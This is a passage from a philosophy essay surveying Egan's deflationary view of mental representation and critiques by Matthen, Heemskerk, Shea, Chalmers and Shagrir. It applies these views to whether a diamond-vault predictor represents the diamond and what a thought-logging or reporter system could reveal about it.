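The second differences change from positive to negative between the third and fourth points, where the brightness jumps. Marr calls such a change of sign a zero-crossing. A steady brightening, such as 10, 20, 30, 40, has second differences of zero, so it has no zero-crossing.

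The example also shows why the real filter smooths the image first. Suppose a row reads 10, 10, 14, 10, 10, with a slightly bright speck in the middle. The second differences are 4, −8, 4, so the sign changes twice even though there is no edge. Averaging each point with its neighbours flattens the speck but leaves a large step easy to find. Marr's theory also relies on comparing results at different scales, because a sharp change that appears at several scales is more likely to come from something in the scene.

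Nothing in this arithmetic is about light. If the six numbers were the loudness of a sound at six successive moments, the same change of sign would mark when the sound grew louder. Egan finds it plausible that each of our senses has such a mechanism. The filter would compute the same function in a brain in a vat, or on a planet where light behaved so differently that the result helped nobody see. This is why she says that the mathematical description specifies the type of mechanism. It is a *function-theoretic description*, which identifies a mechanism by the function it computes, whatever its surroundings.

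A mechanism described in this way does have a kind of content, which Egan calls *mathematical content*. If a device computes second differences, some of its states stand for the input numbers (10 and 50 in the example) and others stand for the output numbers (40 and −40). Egan doubts that any natural relation could account for this content. It is hard to see how causation or evolutionary history could connect the firing of some cells to the number 40 in particular, though vision scientists manage well without an answer.

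Her other main example is a model of reaching by Shadmehr and Wise (2005). When someone reaches for a cup, the brain first uses signals from the muscles and joints to work out where the hand is in the visual field. It then subtracts the hand's position from the cup's. With the hand at (10, 5) and the cup at (30, 20), the difference is (20, 15). Finally, the brain converts this difference into changes in joint angles and keeps correcting the movement until the difference is zero.

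A sailor does the same subtraction if he knows the distance and direction from his home port to both his ship and a buried treasure, and wants to set a course from the ship to the treasure. Egan thinks this comparison shows what the mathematical description adds. We understood subtraction long before anyone applied it to arm movements, so once we learn that the brain subtracts vectors, we can use what we already know about how to carry out that operation.

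### The theory and the gloss

Neither calculation explains, on its own, why anybody sees an edge or gets hold of a cup. If sharp changes in brightness had nothing to do with the objects around us, a creature could compute second differences all day and be none the wiser about its surroundings. The explanation therefore needs some facts about the world as well. Egan lists what belongs to the *theory proper*, the part of a computational account that does the explaining:

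1. the mathematical function that the mechanism computes, such as the Laplacian of a Gaussian;
2. the algorithms, or step-by-step methods, by which it computes that function;
3. the structures that the algorithms maintain, including one that Marr calls EDGE;
4. the processes that operate on those structures;
5. the *ecological component*, which consists of general facts about the normal environment that explain why computing this function is enough for success there.

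For Marr's filter, one such fact is that sharp changes in intensity that coincide at several scales usually mark a physical boundary in the scene. The boundary may be a change in depth, surface angle, lighting or how much light a surface reflects. Marr also relies on more general facts, such as that objects keep their shape as they move. A complete account would also explain how neurons realize the structures and processes.

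Even without the ecological component, the theory would let us predict what the filter does in any environment, including those where it is no use. Egan claims that adding this component also lets us explain why people normally see what is in front of them and why they sometimes fail. No part of the explanation requires us to say that anything in the head represents an edge.

Egan points out that Marr could have named the structure INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17 instead of EDGE without changing the theory, so the name need not count against her view. The structure is defined by its role in processing. Saying that it represents edges is shorthand for ecological facts about when the structure appears and what is normally in the environment when it does.

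This shorthand belongs to what Egan calls the *intentional gloss*, where "intentional" means "about something". The gloss assigns *cognitive content*, such as an edge, a cup or a fly, to the vehicles that the theory describes. It mainly serves to connect the theory with the *explanatory target*, the capacity we set out to explain. We asked how people see what is where, and the scientist answered with second derivatives and facts about surfaces. Saying "this structure represents an edge" lets us recognise that as an answer to our question.

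Content also helps scientists and students keep track of a long process, much as comments do in a computer program. It can stand in for a theory that nobody has worked out yet. Egan points out in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that researchers may describe the brain as working out "shape from shading" well before they know which function it computes or which cells are involved. The description guides their search, even though there is hardly any theory yet for it to gloss. Scientists use similar glosses outside the study of the mind. In a talk, Egan (2018) compared content with Bohr's picture of the atom as a tiny planetary system and with Maxwell's picture of Faraday's lines of force as fluid moving through tubes.

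In *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan says that the relation between a vehicle and its stimulus is an essential part of the theory. Mace and Roskies had taken her to be leaving it out. If certain cells fire when there is an edge, and later processing depends on their firing, the theory has to include both facts. She calls facts of this kind "objective determinants of content". The gloss takes the further step of picking out one of the things that the firing correlates with as what the firing *means*. So if a unit in the predictor is high whenever a screen covers the camera, and the forecasts depend on that unit, Egan can accept both statements.

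Philosophers disagree about whether the theory proper can explain cognition without content. Some, including Matthen (2014) in *Representationalism Defended*, think cognitive content plays a larger role than Egan allows.

### The frog and the fly

Egan relies on the example of a frog to explain why the facts about the vehicle and its surroundings don't settle what it means. A frog shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves across its visual field. In a pond these are usually flies, which are food. Some state of the frog's visual system triggers the tongue, and philosophers have argued for decades over whether that state represents a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing.

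All three normally cause the state, since in the pond they are usually the same object. Evolution doesn't decide the matter either, and philosophers who define content by evolutionary function have defended each of the three answers. Even if we settle on "fly", a problem that goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine remains. Wherever there is a fly, there is also an undetached part of a fly and a brief stage in the life of a fly, and a detector for either would feed the frog equally well. Egan calls looking for the one correct candidate "something of a fool's errand".

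We might be tempted to shrug and say that the state represents all of them. Egan considers this reply and thinks it costs too much, because a representation has to be capable of being wrong, and we can't say when the frog is wrong until we have chosen what its state means. Suppose that it snaps at a fly, at a small edible beetle and at a metal pellet of the kind experimenters use:

| The frog snaps at | If the state means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
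|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A beetle | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| A pellet | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |

The frog's brain may be in the same state in every cell of the table, but whether the frog made a mistake with the beetle depends on the column.

Egan's solution is that we choose the column according to what we are trying to explain. An ecologist interested in the frog's place in the pond will probably say "fly". Someone explaining how the frog survives has reason to say "food", and someone explaining how the prey-catching mechanism works may prefer "small dark moving thing". These choices emphasise different parts of one causal process. "Fly" emphasises what usually sets off the state, while "food" emphasises what happens once the frog has swallowed. We leave out stages and undetached parts of flies because the language of our theories already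 divides the world into flies.

Our interests can't justify just any interpretation. In Egan's example, we could justifiably interpret a system's states as representing the Dow Jones index only if they followed the index, which would almost certainly require market prices to have some causal influence on them. The system must also use the states in a way that helps with the task we are explaining. The frog's state therefore can't mean "It is Tuesday", whatever our interests. These requirements rule out nearly all the candidates, and we choose among the few that remain according to our purposes.

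Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that the frog's state could have a genuine content even if we can't specify it exactly. But Egan needs to show only that the causal and evolutionary facts we know of leave several answers open, and that scientists in practice choose among them by what they want to explain. The frog example supports this conclusion well, though it is weaker evidence that no natural fact *could* decide between "fly" and "food".

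Some philosophers, such as Horgan and Graham, have looked for such a fact inside the mind. They propose that conscious experience has a definite content of its own, which provides enough fixed points to determine what all our unconscious states represent. Egan replies that scientists don't work this way. Her example is Gallistel's account of the Tunisian desert ant, which navigates by keeping a representation of its current position. Gallistel arrived at this description by studying where the ants go and when they get lost, without relying on whether ants have conscious experiences. Egan adds that function-theoretic descriptions apply to artificial computers as well as to brains, and computers presumably have no experiences that could fix what their states mean.

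In the comments under the 2026 précis, where the frog came up again, a reader asked how a scientist can tell which correlations matter to the explanation without first interpreting the animal's inner states. Egan answered that the scientist begins with a capacity, such as catching prey, looks for what in the environment goes along with success, and then tests hypotheses about what the inner states track, all without having to assume that the states mean anything. But Egan also made a substantial concession, writing that explanatory relevance "is, in part, a pragmatic notion". The correlations exist regardless of anyone's interests, but which ones belong in the explanation depends partly on the question we are asking. Explanation-based machine knowledge was attractive because the network itself seemed to determine which correlations belong.

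### A textbook for two planets

Egan's second argument concerns a better visual system than the frog's, in case the trouble seems to lie in the simplicity of frogs. She presents it as a story about publishing, adapted from an example by the philosopher Gabriel Segal, who would not accept her conclusions.

Visua is a mechanism that computes the depth of nearby surfaces by comparing the images in the two eyes. It succeeds partly because its states vary with the edges of objects, and the scientist who studies it describes it as representing edges. Twin Visua is an exact physical duplicate on another planet, Twin Earth, where light behaves differently and the duplicate's states vary with shadows instead. Tracking shadows happens to be a good way to find out what is where on Twin Earth, so Twin Visua is also a visual mechanism. The two mechanisms compute the same functions, use the same algorithms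 and run on the same neural hardware.

The scientist has written a popular textbook about Visua, and her editor wants an edition to sell on both planets. She can keep all the mathematics, the algorithms and the neuroscience, but not the word "edge", because Twin Visua doesn't track edges. "Shadow" wouldn't work either, because Visua doesn't track shadows. So she invents the word "edgedow", which covers both, and writes that the mechanism represents edgedows.

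Sales on Earth fall sharply. Readers wanted to know how we see the things around us, and they complain about the strange vocabulary and about needing the appendices to get from edgedows back to those things. The editor had hoped for an intergalactic edition, with one interpretation that would hold in any environment. She drops the idea and commissions a separate interpretation for each planet to go with the shared account of the mechanism.

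Egan argues that "edgedow" is as respectable as "edge" from a naturalistic point of view. Every edge is an edgedow, so whenever Visua responds to an edge on Earth, it also responds to an edgedow. (Shadows on Earth are edgedows too, but Visua doesn't normally track them.) On her account, we prefer "edge" because we live on Earth and want to know about vision here. She adds that a science of the mind that applied in every environment would consist of the parts that both planets could share, and would probably contain nothing much like ordinary content. In her reply to Mace and Roskies, Egan says that one of her main reasons for separating the theory from the gloss is that scientists want their theories to hold even where a particular gloss doesn't apply.

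The story shows something slightly different from the frog example, where "fly" and "food" are rival answers, each suited to a different question. "Edge" and "edgedow" differ mainly in how general they are. Someone who believes that nature fixes content could accept that Visua represents edges and Twin Visua represents shadows, and say that the editor had simply asked for a word covering two different things. Egan would reply that this describes how scientists on each planet talk, and that they could stop talking that way and still have everything they need to explain the mechanism. So the story will mainly persuade those who already agree that the shared parts and the local facts about light explain everything there is to explain.

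### Mistakes

If Visua represents edges, it should sometimes misrepresent them. Egan's account of error follows from her distinction between theory and gloss. Suppose a shadow falls across a white wall in poor light. The values at a row of points on the retina might then be 50, 50, 50, 10, 10, 10, with second differences of 0, −40, 40, 0. Later stages treat the sign change in the middle as the boundary of an object, and the person sees an edge where there isn't one.

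The mechanism correctly performed the same calculation on the shadow that it performs on an edge. We call the result a mistake because we are explaining how people find the boundaries of objects, and this time the usual calculation wasn't enough. In Egan's terms, we attribute misrepresentation to a device when it carries out its normal mathematical task but fails at the cognitive task we set out to explain.

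The same thing happens in Egan's example of an Ames room, a distorted room that looks normal from one spot. Visitors misjudge its shape even though their visual systems are computing what they always compute. If a creature's *normal* surroundings were like that, and its calculations never helped it to see, we might have no reason to assign its states any visual content, accurate or inaccurate.

Changing the interpretation can also remove the mistake. In the two-planet edition of the textbook, Visua represents edgedows, and a shadow is an edgedow. So when Visua responds to a shadow in poor light, it seems to be correct according to that edition and mistaken according to the original, even though the mechanism is the same in both.

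Another kind of failure doesn't depend on the gloss in this way. If a device overheats, or a drug interferes with it, it may stop computing its usual function. The reaching mechanism might subtract (10, 5) from (30, 20) and get (20, 12) instead of (20, 15). Egan counts this as misrepresentation too, but of a number, because the output no longer stands for the value of the function that the mechanism normally computes. An engineer could discover this fault without knowing whether the mechanism was guiding an arm or a ship, but to discover the mistake about the shadow, she would have to know that the mechanism was supposed to find objects.

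### Why Egan isn't a fictionalist

The publisher's description of Egan's 2025 book presents her view as a third option besides fictionalism and the usual kind of realism, though it may sound like a denial that mental representations exist. Fictionalists do deny this, or nearly, since they hold that talk of inner representations is a useful fiction. Realists of the usual kind hold that such representations are as real as written texts or maps, and that their contents don't depend on what anyone wants to explain.

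Unlike the fictionalists, Egan thinks the vehicles are real. If Marr is right, EDGE is a real structure in the brain that helps to cause what the person does next, which a fictional object could not do. Egan compares vehicles with genes. Molecular biologists group chemical structures as genes because of what they do in producing proteins, and ignore many of their other properties, but genes are still real. A neuroscientist who groups brain states by their role in processing is doing the same kind of thing, and if the resulting theory is well confirmed, we should believe in the vehicles just as we believe in genes.

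Egan also insists that the brain literally computes functions, in the same sense as a hand calculator does, and that computation would explain nothing if it were only a metaphor. Describing a brain as a computer involves some idealization, but so does describing a calculator as one, since no calculator can add every pair of numbers. Kirchhoff disagrees in *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan*, arguing that computational models are too idealized to support realism about what goes on in the brain.

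Egan thinks fictionalism is the right attitude at one stage, when researchers talk of representations but haven't yet identified any structures or processes for the word to refer to. Once they find these vehicles, they no longer need to pretend, because the structures exist and scientists are glossing them as representations.

Egan also disagrees with philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, whose view is usually known as interpretivism. On her account, the vehicles' causal roles don't depend on how theorists interpret them, although their contents do. If all vision scientists stopped working, the filter would still detect zero-crossings and people would still walk around furniture, but nobody would have a reason to say that the filter represented edges.

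Egan (2021), in *Naturalizing Intentionality*, argues that cognitive science can give the study of the mind a naturalistic foundation only if it makes no essential reference to meaning. If scientists explained our ability to think about things by citing inner states that were already about things, they would be assuming what they were supposed to explain. Egan therefore thinks a successful explanation of how the mind represents the world should contain nothing that represents it, though a critic might complain that such a theory leaves out what it was supposed to explain. Similarly, biochemists don't find a vital spark among the molecules of a cell, and we don't conclude that they have failed to explain life. Egan's gloss is meant to bridge the gap that remains between the explanation and what we know from experience, such as the gap between molecules and a living thing, or between second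 differences and seeing a cup.

### Whether the numbers are a gloss too

In 2014 Egan wrote that computational mechanisms have their mathematical contents essentially, unlike their cognitive contents, and in her 2018 talk she recommended being "straightforwardly realist" about mathematical contents. In the 2026 précis, however, Egan writes that there is little point in asking whether the structures involved in reaching *really* represent particular vectors. We describe them as representing vectors because we have described the mechanism as computing subtraction, and the subtraction description is justified if it captures the causal organization behind the capacity. Egan says this way of talking has "a pragmatic rationale, as does all content attribution".

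Most of this was already in Egan's 2014 paper, so it is less of a retreat than it may seem. Near the end of that paper, she said that even the "essential" mathematical content has a pragmatic rationale. Scientists want descriptions that apply to many different tasks and use functions that mathematicians already understand.

The two statements are compatible because, as she explains in a footnote to the same paper, a property is essential only relative to a way of sorting things into types. If we sort mechanisms by the functions they compute, a device that computed sums instead of second differences would be a different type, and its states would have different mathematical contents. The contents are essential in that sense, but we chose to sort mechanisms this way because it is useful.

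According to Orlandi, the book compares mathematical content to measurement, which seems to go further than the 2018 talk. When we say that something has a mass of seven grams, we map masses to numbers in a way that preserves the relations among them. The mapping tells us something true about the object, but the object has no interesting relation to the number seven. Orlandi wonders whether "content" is still the right word if it involves nothing more than this.

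The comparison fits the adding machine rather well. Doubling the number assigned to each of its states was like changing units of measurement, and the machine was still an adder. The comparison fits the slide rule less well, because changing the mapping turned addition into multiplication, and converting grams to ounces doesn't change one operation into another.

We may assign the numbers for pragmatic reasons, but that doesn't make them arbitrary. Once we have decided which states of Marr's filter stand for which numbers, we can't also choose which function it computes. Given a step from 10 to 50, a device that averaged each point with its two neighbours would output numbers between 10 and 50. The filter in the simplified example outputs 40 and −40, so it would be wrong to describe it as an averaging device, whatever the description was meant to explain.

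## The view that content does explanatory work

Some philosophers think that facts about a system rule out wrong answers about whether its states represent things like edges or flies, much as facts about Marr's filter rule out the claim that it averages its inputs, whatever we want to explain. On this view, a scientist who says what an inner state represents may have discovered something. If they are right, a good enough explanation of the predictor could show that one of its states represents the diamond, without anyone having to choose that reading for convenience.

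### The edge and the sphere

Matthen begins with a type of cell in the retina that responds to light in one small patch. Light in the middle of the patch makes the cell fire faster, and light in the surrounding ring makes it fire more slowly. If the whole patch is bright or dark, these effects cancel and the cell fires at its base rate.

An edge with darkness on its left and light on its right now drifts across the patch from left to right. The dark side first covers part of the ring while the middle stays fully lit, so the cell fires above its base rate. Once the dark side covers the middle but not the whole ring, the cell fires below its base rate. Matthen writes this as a function with the value 1 when such an edge is just left of the middle, −1 when it is just right of the middle, and 0 otherwise.

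He offers this in answer to Egan's doubt that any natural relation could connect cells with numbers. The definition mentions only light and position, and an experimenter could check it by recording from the cell. But the recording would show only that the cell has three levels of firing and which pattern of light goes with each. We would still be choosing to label the levels 1, −1 and 0, as we chose the numbers for the adding machine.

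Matthen's case for cognitive content depends on what people do with the results of vision. A lighting effect can look just like a sphere and put the visual system into the same state, C, as a real one. People cup their hands to pick up whatever puts them in state C, and if they see it on a slope, they expect it to roll. They have learned that spheres roll downhill, not that "things that put us in state C" do, and they can recognise spheres without looking. Matthen therefore explains their expectation by saying that they took the thing for a sphere.

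Egan would mention the connection between C and spheres to explain why people usually succeed in grasping things. Matthen thinks we also need it to explain why they act as they do, even when they fail. He adds that the connection might be innate. If children in the Arctic, on the prairie and in the rainforest all came to treat C-objects as spheres, despite their very different surroundings, the interpretation would come from the visual system and not from someone commenting on it.

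Egan (2013), in *Explaining representation*, replied that Matthen hadn't properly tested her claim. She argued that to show content is essential to a theory, one has to examine what actual computational models imply about the same mechanism in other circumstances. She agreed that a scientist must study an animal's environment to work out what its visual system computes, but said this doesn't mean the environment belongs in the description of the system itself. She suspected that the real disagreement was about conscious experience, and that Matthen would accept an explanation of vision only if its contents were continuous with how things look to us.

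Egan's view can account for the person's expectation that the object will roll. Past dealings with spheres connected some inner state to the expectation of rolling, and C now activates that state. This explanation mentions spheres, but as part of the person's history and surroundings, which Egan's theory already includes. So Matthen seems right that we can't leave spheres out of the explanation, though this doesn't yet show that C *means* "sphere".

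Egan also said in her reply that some computational models have no representations, so anyone hoping to read off the contents of a neural network may find none. Her examples, which had no structures that we would naturally interpret as representations, included parallel distributed processing networks (an earlier type of neural network) and massive cellular automata (the family that includes the Game of Life).

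### Faces in 50 numbers

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) closely examines a scientific study, as Egan asked. He accepts her two tests: content belongs in an explanation only if scientists sort inner states partly by what they represent, and only if a natural relation determines what they represent, regardless of anyone's wish to communicate clearly. Heemskerk reads the first test strictly, requiring that a change in content change either how well the system does its job or how it does it.

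His example is Chang and Tsao's *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), a study of brain cells in macaques. As Heemskerk describes it, the researchers marked landmarks by hand on images of 200 faces. They used principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that account for most of the variation, and kept 25 dimensions of shape. The first of these combined the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Another 25 dimensions covered appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. Software generated new faces by giving all 50 dimensions random values, and the researchers recorded how individual cells responded.

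On average, each cell responded to about six of the 50 dimensions. In one region most cells responded to shape, and in another most responded to appearance. Using about 200 cells, the researchers could very accurately reconstruct the face a monkey had seen.

According to the study, cells of both types compute a dot product, which means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose that four numbers describe a face, two for shape and two for appearance, and that one face is (2, 1, 3, 0). A shape cell might weight these by (1, 2, 0, 0) and an appearance cell by (0, 0, 1, 1):

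- Shape cell: 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 4
- Appearance cell: 2 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 3

Chang and Tsao distinguish these cells by whether they respond to shape or appearance, and Heemskerk takes this to mean that they sort the cells by content. Heemskerk argues that the mathematics doesn't distinguish the two types, because both compute a dot product. Their location doesn't either, since each region contains some cells of the other type.

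But the two cells compute different functions. If the third number rises from 3 to 5, the appearance cell's output rises to 5 and the shape cell's stays at 4. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights, which we can discover only by finding out which features of a face each cell responds to. That is true, but Egan never required the mathematics to explain its own details. We also need measurements to find out how widely Marr's filter smooths an image. Once we have measured the weights, they are part of the function, and the fact that certain inputs go with certain features of faces is part of the ecological component.

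Heemskerk also describes a thought experiment in which all faces become as flat as a mannequin's and each one emits its own sound. The cells that used to respond to shape now respond to sound, and later stages can use the new information. The animal either stops recognising faces or recognises them by a different method, so the change in content has changed the system. But he has to assume that the cells receive signals from something sensitive to sound, which would mean different wiring or at least different inputs. In Egan's two-planet example, the content changes even though the machinery stays exactly the same.

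His treatment of the second test is more promising. Neuroscientists often work out what they can decode from a group of cells, when they should ask what the rest of the brain can decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue. A researcher with an electrode can tell the colours apart, but the animal can't if every later cell treats anything above 50 as 50. Heemskerk would restrict content to what earlier stages can detect and later stages can recover. This would rule out contents such as "grue", the philosophers' example of a colour that is green if seen before a certain date and blue if seen after it, because the animal has no way to switch from one to the other on that date.

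The study shows that the cells correlate with features of faces, but not that the brain uses the correlation, since the researchers did the decoding themselves. They suggest that the macaque's brain does something similar, and Heemskerk acknowledges that this still needs testing. Even if the brain does this, these limits can't distinguish between two features that always take the same values. The monkeys were looking at computer-generated pictures, so the 50 numbers describe an arrangement of eyes and nose on a screen just as well as they describe a head. Heemskerk accepts some ambiguity as harmless if it makes no difference to the phenomena that scientists have isolated. It may well be harmless here, but it matters to the owner of the vault, who needs to distinguish a diamond from a picture of one.

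### Why the rat sets off in the right direction

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea looks for the natural relation in the history of a system's successes. He calls an output a *task function* if the system produces it across a range of inputs and conditions, and if something explains why the system came to produce it. The explanation may be that evolution favoured the output, that the system learned it from feedback, or that it helps an organism stay alive. For a machine, the explanation can be that someone designed it to produce that output.

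Systems often do this by exploiting a relation between their inner states and the world. The relation may be a correlation or a similarity of structure, like the one between a map and a city. On Shea's account, a state represents something if it stands in such a relation to that thing and an algorithm crucial to the task function uses the state. Correct representation then explains why the system succeeds, and misrepresentation explains why it fails.

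One of Shea's examples is a rat in a maze. The rat sets off from location L in a certain direction and finds food, and the food reinforces both the behaviour and the computation that led to it. A cell in its brain fires when it is at L. Suppose the rat spends 5% of its time at L but is there 80% of the time when the cell fires. This is enough for Shea, who requires only that a correlation make a condition more likely. But the cell's firing would also correlate with a little black dot on the floor, if there is one at L, and with the angles between the landmarks that the rat can see from there.

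Shea chooses between these by asking what caused the behaviour to be reinforced. Setting off in that direction led to food because the rat was at L, and the dot played no causal role. An explanation that mentioned the dot would also have to include the fact that a rat near the dot is probably at L. Being at L explains the reinforcement without that addition, so Shea concludes that the cell represents being at L. He calls this kind of direct causal explanation "unmediated".

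Many states affect behaviour only through other states. In another of his cases, an animal reaches for a moving object, and learning reinforces the reach because the object was moving in that direction. One inner state correlates with the object's direction, and the animal computes it from earlier states that correlate with colour and with motion at particular points. Colour doesn't directly explain why the reach succeeded, but it helps explain why the later state is a good guide to the object's direction, because the steps inside the animal correspond to a set of conditions outside it. The earlier states represent those conditions. This requirement is demanding because the interpretation has to make sense of a whole sequence of steps at once.

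Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, a review of Shea's book, argues that the use of the word "unmediated" relies on an unstated preference of the theorist. When a frog catches a fly, its inner state really depends on the fly, the food and the small dark moving thing. If we have already described the frog's task as getting food, an explanation that mentions food is the easiest to follow, but what theorists find easy to follow can't determine content in nature.

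Shea replies that the difference is causal. A fly helps a frog survive because it is nutritious, not because it is black. He admits that the causes may leave some things undecided, such as whether the state represents flies or nutritious flying objects. His answer seems good if we want to know what made the behaviour persist, but someone who wants to know when the cells fire will look at other properties. Egan cites the philosopher Karen Neander, who thinks the corresponding cells in toads represent a moving, wormlike stimulus. The cells respond to such a stimulus even if it is inedible, and they don't respond to food that looks different.

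Shea doesn't think it is up to us whether to look at persistence or at firing. He takes history, exploitable relation and algorithm to form a natural grouping, and he thinks this grouping explains why talk of representation is so useful across the sciences. In his view, this makes content as objective as anything else in biology.

Egan accepts nearly all the parts of this view. Her ecological component already includes the correlations, and she agrees that a full explanation must mention them. She also agrees that we would miss something if we listed each stimulus and movement separately, because many different stimuli lead to the same inner state and many different movements lead to the same result. But we can say all this by referring to the inner state and what it correlates with, so she doesn't think it's essential to add that the state represents what it correlates with. Shea calls this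 a disagreement about a label, which Egan denies.

Egan and Shea differ on what counts as a mistake, which is the part that matters most for the vault. Shea points out that we can't tell from correlations alone which outcomes are successes. For Egan, that depends on the capacity somebody wants to explain, whereas for Shea it depends on which outcomes evolution, learning or a designer favoured, and that could remain settled even if no scientist were interested in it.

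Shea's theory also has to deal with another candidate for what his rat's place cells represent. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* notes that the firing of place cells correlates with an animal's intended movements as well as its location, and that they tend to fire before the animal changes direction. Going in the right direction is surely a cause of finding food, so the test that eliminated the black dot doesn't obviously eliminate intended movement. Shea could say that only "the rat is at L" fits the rest of the computation, but he would have to show this for the whole circuit.

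The same paper suggests a way to avoid the dispute. Talk of representation may help scientists build and understand causal models of the brain, and we can study how it helps without first deciding what property it refers to. This gives content a real role in science without giving the owner of the vault a fact to discover.

### A log of a machine's thoughts

In a rough draft titled *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) takes such theories as a starting point for finding out the *propositional attitudes* of AI systems. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the diamond is gone, and an attitude is a way of relating to it, such as believing, wanting or supposing it. Finding that the concepts "diamond" and "gone" are active isn't enough to identify an attitude, because a system might combine them in a belief or in a goal.

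Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, in which a second system records these attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. ARC's reporter answers people's questions, while an ideal log would also include things nobody had thought to ask about. No log could include every attitude, because a system that believes the diamond is gone arguably also believes that the diamond is gone or it is raining, and so on without end. Chalmers would therefore record only active judgements or the most significant attitudes.

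The log would depend on facts about the system's algorithm, weights, activity and history, and probably on facts about its environment too. Chalmers divides the main theories of how such facts determine content into two groups. Information theories appeal to what a state correlates with under the relevant conditions, which for a network might be its training conditions. Use theories appeal to what the state goes on to do. Information theories work fairly well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use theories work better for those concepts but often leave several interpretations open. He notes that philosophers increasingly combine the two approaches, and that nobody has anything close to a complete theory. He thinks it isn't obvious whether one is possible.

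Chalmers also doesn't expect a definite answer in every case. A language model may give different answers to the same question depending on the wording, and he compares this with "in-between believing", the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's term for people who neither quite believe something nor quite fail to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes a similar view from Herrmann and Levinstein, who give four criteria for belief and hold that a state can meet them to varying degrees.

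Chalmers avoids arguing over whether machines have minds by allowing for "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can then represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. He thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes over which is the real one are partly verbal.

Chalmers concedes that we could in principle explain everything a system does by its algorithm and its surroundings. But he thinks we would lose something by leaving out attitudes, because explanations that use them are easier for people to follow, give the system's reasons and capture generalisations that the algorithm obscures. Egan could readily accept the first advantage, since her gloss serves that purpose. She would have more trouble with the generalisations, though her answer to Shea suggests that she would try to state them in terms of vehicles and correlations.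 Chalmers claims only that explanations in terms of attitudes are useful for many purposes, not that they are the best ones.

### What would have to be true of the predictor

If one of these accounts is correct and the predictor meets its conditions, "The predictor represents the diamond" could be true regardless of our purposes. On Matthen's account, we would look at how the predictor responds. Its responses are forecasts for many sensors rather than hand movements, and a state that represented the diamond should affect all those forecasts as a diamond would affect the sensors. A good fake might affect the sensors in the same way, so we would need cases in which a diamond and a fake affect them differently, and the predictor's forecasts would have to reflect the difference.

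Heemskerk would first need a precise substitute for the word "diamond", perhaps a certain arrangement of carbon atoms on the pedestal. He concedes that even "face" is only a gloss in his own example, because Chang and Tsao never gave it a technical definition. We would then have to show that later stages of the predictor recover and use information about how the atoms are arranged, not merely about how the footage will look.

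Shea's account would require evidence about training. Training rewards predictions that match the footage, so the predictor's final output most plausibly represents footage. The diamond could still be represented at an earlier step, as colour was for the animal reaching for a moving object. If the predictor computes where the diamond is, then how light will reflect from it, and then what the camera will show, its steps correspond to events in the room. A predictor that uses some shortcut to get from old pixels to new ones might forecast just as well without representing the diamond.

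Success on Shea's terms would also have an awkward consequence. Suppose training gave some state the content "the diamond is on the pedestal", and a thief then takes the diamond from behind a screen. If the state stays active because the footage hasn't changed, the predictor misrepresents the room. A reporter that faithfully passed on this content would tell the owner that his diamond was safe. And since design can establish a task function, what the predictor represents may depend partly on what its makers wanted it to do, even if not on what a later interpreter wants to know.

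Chalmers would need the complete theory that nobody yet has, and it would have to show that information and use together pick out the diamond over every rival candidate for the content. He would also need to identify the attitude the predictor takes toward that content. The vault's search procedure runs the predictor on plans that nobody has carried out, so a state meaning "the diamond is gone" might be part of a supposition about what would happen under one of those plans. The diamond could still be on its pedestal at the time, and the predictor could represent that as well.

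## The view that computation itself depends on interpretation

Egan and many of the philosophers who reject her view of content assume that a mechanism computes a definite function and that scientists can find out which. So even if the meaning of the predictor's states were up to us, the owner of the vault could still rely on what the predictor computes. Several critics think the owner can't, because choosing a function also involves interpretation. If they are right, our interests affect the explanation as well as the gloss on it.

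### One device, two functions

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes an electrical device with two inputs and one output. Call 7 to 10 volts high, 4 to 6 volts medium and 0 to 3 volts low. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise:

| | Second input high | Second input medium | Second input low |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input high | High | Medium | Medium |
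| First input medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| First input low | Medium | Medium | Low |

Digital engineers usually sort voltages into two groups and call the higher group 1 and the lower group 0. We can sort this device's low, medium and high voltages in two ways, using the same grouping for the inputs and the output. If we group medium with low, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If we group medium with high, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the device is an OR gate.

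Suppose the inputs are 8 volts and 2 volts, and the output is 5 volts. On either grouping, the inputs are 1 and 0. The same 5-volt output is 0 if we describe the device as an AND gate and 1 if we describe it as an OR gate.

Not every grouping works. If we put high with low and left medium on its own, two inputs from the first group would sometimes give a high output (8 and 8 volts) and sometimes a medium one (8 and 2 volts), so the device would not compute a function under that grouping. The example is therefore more modest than the arguments of Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed, roughly, that almost every physical system implements every computation. Shagrir needs only the claim that some systems implement more than one.

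Larger circuits have the same problem. The philosopher Ned Block described a simple adding circuit that sends two binary digits to an AND gate and an XOR gate (whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1). Given 1 and 1, the gates return 1 and 0, which is binary for two. Shagrir shows how to build both gates from three-level parts so that, if we move medium to the other group, the circuit consists of two OR gates. Given 1 and 1, it then returns 1 and 1, which is binary for three, so it isn't adding on this grouping. He argues that we could build a circuit of any size that computes something different when we regroup the levels.

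### From two functions to a gloss

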